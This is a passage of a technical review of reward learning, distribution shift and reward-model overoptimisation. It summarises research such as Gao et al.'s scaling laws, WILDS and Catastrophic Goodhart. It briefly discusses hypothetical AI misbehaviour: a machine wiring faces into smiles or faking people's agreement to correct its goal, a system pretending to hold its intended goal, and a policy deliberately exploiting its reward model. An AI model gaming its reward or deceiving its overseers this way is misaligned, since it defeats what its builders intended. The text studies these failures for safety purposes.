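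Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would be a dangerous goal. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser would still match its labels, but smiles would no longer be evidence of happiness, the intended criterion. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky objects that the machine could then manufacture imitations of people agreeing.

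### Cases that the labellers never considered

People easily reject the smiley face, but in other new cases they don't yet know the right label. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine that had learned to tell the living from the dead using correctly labelled pictures from ancient Greece would not be able to determine from them whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the labellers never had to weigh the considerations that divided her family.

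More labels from ancient Greece wouldn't help, even if the learner had an ideal inductive bias. Such a learner might recover exactly the concept the labellers used, but that concept wouldn't cover the Schiavo case. People had to extend it by arguing about what they valued.

The example is less convincing for a model that has learned from more than labels. A language model's training text includes arguments about medicine, law and death, so it may predict how people would reason about a new case. But the text contains arguments on several sides, so the model still needs some way to choose between them, and its builders make a moral choice if, for instance, they have it follow the majority.

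### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Since 2008, neural networks have learned many human concepts from examples. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this success to challenge Yudkowsky's related claim that human values are fragile. He had argued that if a machine's goal left out a single component of those values, such as people's dislike of boredom, the result might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face is fragile in the same sense, because it looks wrong without a nose, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave the nose out.

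Grace compares a person who leaves out boredom when trying to write down human values to a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. A system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors, and they shrink further with more data. She also points out that people learn their values partly from examples and end up differing from one another, so a machine might not need to match anyone exactly. She makes an exception for a machine that only pretends to have the goal its builders intended.

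Critics replied that producing typical faces is a different task from finding whatever a face recogniser scores highest. Suppose a recogniser gives ordinary faces scores of up to 10, but one image in every 100,000 is a strange one that it mistakenly scores at 50. An image picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being strange, but the highest-scoring image in a million will almost certainly be strange, even though the recogniser is 99.999% accurate in both cases. A machine that tries to maximise a proxy's score is likewise searching for the highest score.

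Grace's defenders answered that image generators don't work by searching for the highest score. Setting a face generator's random inputs to their central values produces a normal face. Some systems combine a score with a preference for typical images, and a planning system could do the same. The critics accepted that this helps, but said that it gives up some of the score to stay close to familiar examples. The KL penalty in reward-model training does the same. Staying close to familiar examples does little harm with faces, because good faces are typical, but it might prevent a machine from finding a good plan unlike anything people have tried.

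Grace's evidence weakens the argument. Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts might lead us to expect that a learner will usually settle on something bizarre, and networks trained on large, varied sets of photographs mostly don't. But realistic faces don't refute the 2008 essay, where Yudkowsky already allowed that the machine might make "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face". They also show that a learned concept works on typical examples, but not that it works on the examples with the highest scores.

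Some critics also argued that an advanced machine would understand human values anyway, and that the hard part is making it act on them. In Hibbard's plan, the builders finalise the recogniser before the intelligent machine exists. The machine might later understand happiness better than they did, but its goal would still be the old recogniser's output.

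## How accuracy changes when the inputs change by themselves

Most proxies meet unfamiliar inputs because circumstances change. A hospital changes how it stains tissue, or a chatbot that launched in English gains users who write in French. A machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces is searching for whatever its recogniser scores highest, but in these cases nobody is searching for the proxy's mistakes, so how much accuracy falls depends on how the new inputs happen to differ from the old ones.

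### Reweighting the old examples

The easiest shift to handle is a new mixture of familiar inputs. Suppose builders must choose between two models that judge a chatbot's health answers. They have 1,000 labelled examples, 900 from conversations with adults and 100 from conversations with teenagers, but half of the chatbot's future users will be teenagers.

| | Errors on 900 adult examples | Errors on 100 teenage examples | Error rate, old mixture | Error rate, new mixture |
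|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 | 30 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Model B | 72 | 10 | 8.2% | 9% |

Model A makes fewer errors on an ordinary held-out test, although model B will make about half as many in use. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each example by how common its kind will be in use, divided by how common that kind is in the data. An adult example gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 and a teenage one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Model A's weighted errors are 36 × 0.556 + 30 × 5 = 170 out of 1,000, and model B's are 72 × 0.556 + 10 × 5 = 90.

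Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples now have much more influence than the rest. The 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 360 drawn from the new mixture, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. If the data had included only one teenager, that example would have a weight of 500, and its label would determine half of the result.

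If the data included no teenagers, the weight would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. The builders would know only that model A makes fewer errors on adults, so they would choose the worse model. Importance weighting also assumes that the teenagers in the data resemble the future ones, and that the right label for a given input stays the same.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a result that makes neither assumption. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from current users' email and now has to work for a new user. For any classifier h from a given set of candidates,

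error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The full version adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

A held-out test estimates the first term. The second measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that affect how often the candidate filters disagree. Two filters may disagree at different rates on the old email and the new user's, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. If two filters disagree on 2% of the old email and 20% of the new, ½d is at least 0.18. Calculating these rates doesn't require labels for the new email, since it doesn't matter which filter is right.

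λ is the smallest sum of old-setting and new-setting error rates that any one candidate classifier achieves. It is low if some single classifier would do well in both settings.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the old setting, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding ½d to these error rates gives the bound.

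Checking λ requires labels from the new setting. In the textbook example where cats and dogs swap labels overnight, d is zero because the pictures don't change, and a perfect classifier has an old error rate of zero. But any classifier that gets a picture right under the old labels gets it wrong under the new ones, so its two error rates add up to 1 and λ is 1. The bound on the new error rate is therefore 1, and the previously perfect classifier is in fact wrong every time. A builder with only unlabelled pictures couldn't distinguish this case from one where the labels stayed the same and λ was zero.

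A few new labels can also improve training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight α to its errors on new examples and 1 − α to its errors on old ones. Its penalty for the difference between the settings is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A higher α reduces this penalty but makes the learner rely more on a small sample, so the best α depends on how much data the builders have from each setting.

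The bound is often too loose to be useful. If two candidates agree on every English text and disagree on every French one, ½d is 1, and moving from English to French could in principle produce any error rate. Researchers have to test models on shifted data to find out what usually happens.

### Tumours and toxic comments

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue. Pathologists had marked the tumours on 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The researchers trained classifiers on slides from three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, whose slides looked least like the others.

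Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the first three hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. Guessing would score 50%. The 93.2% may be slightly too high, because those patches came from the same slides as the training patches. To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. The slides vary between hospitals mostly because the hospitals stain tissue differently. Varying the colours of the training images can help, but three general-purpose methods for handling changes in the inputs did no better than ordinary training.

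Another dataset contains comments on online articles. At least ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority verdict became its label. A standard classifier was 92.2% accurate overall. Koh and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mentioned each of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. Accuracy was 56.0% in the worst of these 16 groups.

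Every group appeared in the training data, so reweighting could help. Giving toxic comments, which were a minority, as much total weight as non-toxic ones raised accuracy in the worst group to 69.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 89.8%. Also balancing by whether a comment mentioned Black people brought no significant improvement. With a similar method, the classifier was right about 92.6% of the non-toxic comments that mentioned Christians but only 72.2% of those that mentioned Black people, so it marked more than a quarter of the latter as toxic. Some of the gap between groups may come from the labels, since people may disagree more about comments on certain identities.

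Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large falls in accuracy. They left out others in which a real shift had little effect on accuracy, such as one of Yelp reviews from different users and periods. WILDS is therefore good evidence that large falls happen, but not of how common they are. Researchers still use its datasets. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, uses Camelyon17 as one of its tests of whether a model's confidence stays calibrated.

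### When accuracy in the two settings moves together

A shift can lower every model's accuracy without changing which model is most accurate. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this by testing more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on both held-out and shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%.

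The points often lay almost on a straight line. For 1,060 models tested on a rebuilt version of a standard photograph test, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on later years and scored on their worst region, it accounted for 98.4%. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line, so improving ordinary held-out accuracy also improved accuracy after the shift.

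Miller and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how this could happen. Two categories form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together and pushes them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random push is almost at right angles to the direction any particular classifier relies on, so the choice of classifier makes little difference. In one simulation, the centres move 30% closer together, which would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 82%, or from 97% to about 91%.

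The relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data has clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Starting from networks already trained on ordinary photographs did not tighten the relationship. Heavily varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. Adding plain random noise to photographs also disrupted the relationship, and a straight line then accounted for only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, that figure rose to 93%, as their simplified model would predict.

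These lines also span models of very different quality, so they are less helpful for choosing among near-identical candidates, such as the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained, whose ordinary scores barely differed. A hospital about to install a tumour classifier can't tell from the old test results whether that classifier will be one of the exceptions.

### A reward model reads French

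In 2023, LeVine and colleagues ran an early test of how a reward model performs under distribution shift. The model had learned from people's choices between pairs of English summaries, with the source text as the prompt and the two summaries as the responses. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages over the three languages.

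| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, much more than translating the prompts did. That drop is about 30% of the model's original advantage over guessing. The model's confidence did not fall to match, so its calibration error rose. The results were almost the same in all three languages.

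LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. As they scrambled the responses more, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and calibration was poor. With very heavy scrambling, confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on normal English, though good calibration doesn't make a model useful. The researchers also point out that the original human choice may no longer be correct once both summaries are mostly nonsense.

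Scrambling the prompts had surprisingly little effect on accuracy, even when every word was random. The model may have been scoring the summaries largely on their own qualities, such as how well they read. That would not be robustness, since nobody can judge whether a summary is faithful without reading the original.

The test covered one small reward model on one task, and the translations may have introduced errors. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that scores for translated responses were unreliable and attributed this to translation distorting the text. The lost accuracy in LeVine and colleagues' test could therefore come partly from summaries distorted by translation and partly from unfamiliar languages.

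### Explicit and implicit reward models

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, so it can also serve as a reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared these implicit reward models with explicit ones, which output a score directly. They trained both kinds from three language models on each of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out comparisons from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets.

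Averaged over the nine combinations, the explicit and implicit models were both about 77% accurate on held-out comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit models 63.5%. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% for the implicit models, which fits this 2.8-point gap. Both kinds lost much more accuracy, at least ten points, between the held-out comparisons and the other datasets.

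Not all of that loss is due to shift, because some datasets are harder than others. Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. Some of Lin and colleagues' results allow this comparison. The table gives the accuracy of explicit models built from Gemma-2B, a small language model.

| Training data | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
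|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

On Chatbot Arena's comparisons, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena itself, perhaps because UltraFeedback has about 15 times as many comparisons. On HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between an assistant's responses, the models trained on the other two sets were 12 and 16 points behind the one trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, while people chose them in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, so part of the difference may be due to the judges using different criteria. If so, λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound would be large, and more unlabelled text would not reveal it.

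Implicit models can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, implicit models picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for explicit models, but the implicit models could not write a single correct route. This is evidence against one proposed explanation for their weakness, that their task is harder because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them.

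Razin and colleagues argue that the important difference is how each kind of reward model calculates its score. An implicit model uses the probabilities of individual tokens, so training that makes "avoid ibuprofen" more likely may not change the probability of "stay away from ibuprofen", or may even lower it. An explicit model uses the network's internal representation of the response, which can be similar for both phrases.

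Their experiments support this account. They trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. The explicit models usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. So the advantage Lin and colleagues found for explicit models depends on how the inputs change.

### Other languages, other preferences and newer policies

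Later tests cover many more languages. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found they did significantly worse outside English. They did better in languages with more available data and on higher-quality translations. Training data accounts for some of this gap. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models trained only on English led on an English test but fell behind on multilingual ones. Its own 14-billion-parameter model, trained on data in many languages, averaged 85.0%, about four points more than an earlier multilingual model over three times its size.

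The gap has probably narrowed as models have improved. In *CroCo* (2026), a newer reward model and a general language model acting as a judge both beat the models that *M-RewardBench* originally tested. New human labels also help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected human comparisons across more tasks and languages. A reward model trained only on the multilingual part scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, the test that sets style against substance, up from a previous best of 70.1%. The same starting model trained on the best older dataset scored more than five points lower, so the new labels explain a good part of the improvement.

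Reward models have more trouble when users want different things. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built 1,097 test cases in which the prompt conveys a particular preference, and added two paraphrases of each prompt because people express the same wish in different words. The best of the 24 reward models they tested picked the right response in only 49.27% of cases, though each case has several candidates, so guessing at random would score below 50%. A reward model whose scores depend little on the prompt, as seemed true of LeVine and colleagues' model, would do badly on this test.

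Each new language model also produces responses unlike those that existing reward models were trained on. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the older responses in UltraFeedback, then tested them on responses that two versions of Llama 3 gave to the same kinds of prompt, using labels from GPT-4. The explicit model was again more accurate than the implicit one.

They also checked whether this matters for training a policy. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to every prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst, and the researchers trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The policy initially won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4. After two rounds, it won 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

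In this experiment the shift is no longer accidental, because each round makes the policy more likely to write whatever the reward model scored highest, including anything it overrates. Miller and colleagues' simplified model produces a straight line only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, two classifiers that were equally accurate before the shift can differ widely in accuracy after it.

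## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned proxy

A reward model gives its highest scores both to the best responses and to those it overrates most, so a system that selects for high scores finds both. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question. Ten are good and deserve a 3, and 90 are mediocre and deserve a 2. The reward model overrates a random tenth of each group by two points and scores the rest correctly. One good answer therefore scores 5 and nine mediocre ones score 4, while the other nine good answers score 3. If the system keeps the ten highest-scoring answers, it keeps the ten overrated ones. Their average score is 4.1, but their average quality is 2.1, the same as for all 100.

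Selection gains nothing in this example, but in other cases it can do harm. Overoptimisation means optimising a policy against a proxy past the point where true quality starts to fall.

The general idea predates reward models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version doesn't explain why the measure fails, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

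### Selecting on noise

In regressional Goodhart, a proxy's score equals the true quality plus random noise. A high score is evidence of both high quality and positive noise, so the true quality of a high-scoring response is usually lower than its score.

If quality and noise are independent and have normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in score is real. The two parts are interchangeable, so a response that scores 4 points above average owes 2 points to each, on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule, with score and quality both measured from their averages:

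expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Suppose true quality and the proxy's error both have variance 1. In best-of-16 sampling, the winning response's proxy score is about 2.5 points above average, and its true quality is about 1.25 points above average. In best-of-1,000 sampling, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. True quality keeps improving as the number of samples grows, but the proxy overstates the improvement by a growing amount.

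Noise of this kind can't make true quality fall, however strongly the system selects for high scores. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. If every score is equally noisy, the discount doesn't change which response ranks first. It can change the order when some scores are noisier than others. With a quality variance of 1, a score of 4 with a noise variance of 1 implies an expected quality of 2, while a score of 5 with a noise variance of 4 implies only 1.

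So if true quality rises and then falls in an experiment, either the noise doesn't meet these conditions or another mechanism causes the fall.

### Selecting outside the labelled range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes responses into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the true quality of an answer that is L hundred words long is 4L − 0.5L², and that people have labelled only answers of up to 100 words. The straight line 3.5L fits those labels to within 0.125 points. A policy trained against this line will write longer and longer answers. At 400 words, the line gives a score of 14, while the true quality is 8, its maximum. At 800 words, the score has doubled to 28 and the true quality has fallen to zero.

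Manheim and Garrabrant call this case model insufficiency, because the proxy is simpler than the true relationship and nobody could see the difference within the observed range. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the proxy has learned the right relationship for the observed region but a different one holds elsewhere. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, respectively, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

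Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it reflects. People who know a subject well may write longer answers about it, so length predicts quality among ordinary answers, but padding an answer adds no knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who coaches pupils in test-taking, after which scores on two tests are less closely correlated.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding live ones to collect the money. A policy could similarly exploit a reward model on purpose if it understood how the model worked. The other mechanisms don't require that understanding, because ordinary training reinforces any response the proxy overrates.

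### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take far more human judgements than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally trained for InstructGPT, as the true quality and called it the gold reward. This model compared pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold reward.

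The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe the gold reward if d stands for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

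The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. A proxy with the same α and half that β would peak twice as far out and twice as high. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

For best-of-n sampling, the researchers calculated the divergence with a formula:

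KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, so d is about 2.43. The invented curve above would peak at 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. Its gold reward would fall back to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n users are unlikely ever to see it fall that far.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. Few curve fits in this field have passed a test like that. The extrapolation covers a fairly small range, though, because n = 60,000 corresponds to only 10.0 nats of KL divergence, and d rises only from 2.43 to 3.16. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. Its slope at zero is infinite, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or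 needed an extra parameter.

Larger proxies were more robust, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More labels helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A policy with six billion parameters started better than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

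One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that the smallest of these searches and the larger ones picked with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
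| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples the system had the right answer, but with more samples it found answers that the proxy scored higher. Results for single prompts are much more erratic than the averages, and here the gold reward recovers at the end. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so the scores this experiment treats as the truth are sometimes wrong.

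Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's types to interpret their curves. They attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, and most of β, and therefore most of the fall, to extremal Goodhart. This is plausible because the simple kind of noise can't produce a fall, but they didn't test it separately. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

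The gold model makes the experiment easier than real training in one respect. It is a reward model built much like the proxies, so it may share biases with them that people don't have. A policy could exploit a shared bias without lowering the gold reward. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### How much improvement the labels can support

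Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In this model each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. If a dataset holds M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, then

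average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The bound is the lower of two ceilings, one from the labels and one from the divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any other response, which can be expected only to be average. Of the 2M, about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect ranking of those would only allow the policy to pick the best one, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of doing no better than average.)

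The divergence ceiling comes from a standard inequality. For any positive number t, a policy that has moved K nats gains at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A budget of 8 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 4σ.

The data ceiling rises very slowly with the number of labels. With p = 1, it is √(2 × ln 600,001), or about 5.2σ, for 300,000 comparisons and about 5.6σ for three million, so ten times as many labels raise it by about 8%. They also raise the largest useful divergence budget by only 2.3 nats, from 13.3 to 15.6. Any further divergence lets the policy go beyond what its labels can support.

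The achievable gain may be lower than the upper bound. To prove that a policy can get close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set of responses. With M comparisons, they can rank about √(2M) responses. For 300,000 comparisons that is about 775 responses, and the best of 775 normal draws averages about 3.2σ above the mean. For very large datasets and budgets, the upper bound is at most √2 times the guaranteed gain.

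To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of responses per prompt. The researchers trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward for any N.

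For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Increasing M brought strongly diminishing returns at every proxy size. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because ln M accounted for 99.0% for the smallest proxy, too close to 99.2% to distinguish the two, and each fit used only ten models. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M. When the researchers made the labels noisy, so that about a third differed from the gold model's preference, the fits fell to around 95% or 96%, and ln M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

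The theory is highly idealised. It treats responses as independent, so comparing two of them provides no information about a third, whereas a reward model is useful only because it generalises from labelled responses to new ones. The number p stands in for some of this generalisation, but nobody has measured it. The gold rewards also weren't quite normally distributed. The researchers used no human labels and didn't train a policy, although they also tried reweighting the responses, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They chose the best N using the gold rewards, which a developer wouldn't have.

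The theory is also better at explaining why true quality stops improving than why it falls. The proxy in its proof scores each response at its expected quality given the labels. Optimising such a score can fail to raise true quality but can't lower it on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this idealised proxy.

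### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

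As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data and got worse with further training. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. The accuracy of a policy's implicit reward was a poor guide to the quality of its summaries.

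DPO has no fixed scorer, so the explanation can't be that the policy found errors in one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a starting policy gives responses A, B and C a third of the probability each. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's loss depends only on how far training has raised the probability of A relative to B. A policy that writes A and B 49.5% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 0.5% of the time each and C 99% of the time. The labels don't rule out the second policy, though they give no reason to prefer C.

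This also happened in an experiment with a small neural network trained on a toy problem with a single labelled comparison. All three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the comparison, and both labelled sequences became less likely.

GPT-4 made the judgements, so the measured decline is in GPT-4's preferences. The decline also appeared with a different language model and with a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

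### Rare but enormous errors

The reassuring result about noise assumed that errors follow a normal distribution, which makes enormous errors almost impossible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal.

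Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this idea to KL limits. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that a response scores above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. Responses scoring above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A new policy could write them once in every 1,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average score by at least about 1 point, at a cost of only

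0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.014 nats

If the policy instead wrote an answer scoring above 10,000 once in every 10,000 answers, its average score would still rise by about a point, and the divergence would fall to 0.002 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no divergence. If those high scores are errors, true quality barely changes. With a normal distribution, the first of these changes would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

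Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

A test for heavy tails covered two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. The scores of random token sequences were harder to interpret for the larger model, but still fitted a light tail. A search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored about 1.9 points above the average, but a language model was very unlikely to produce it. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, and would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

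Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, although the hopeful result seems to imply that it shouldn't happen if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality. In their example, the noise averages zero at every level of quality but affects only mediocre responses. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one point of the average get noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none.

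Keeping every response that scores above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Keeping only those above 3 reduces it to about 0.34, because most of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors. Stricter selection is therefore harmful here, even though the noise is unbiased and has light tails. (At still higher thresholds, the average rises back towards 1, the top of the noisy range. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis without assuming independence.

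### Whether a KL limit helps

Limiting KL divergence helps to some extent, since a policy that stops before gold reward peaks avoids the later decline. But when Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, and it widened the gap between proxy score and gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

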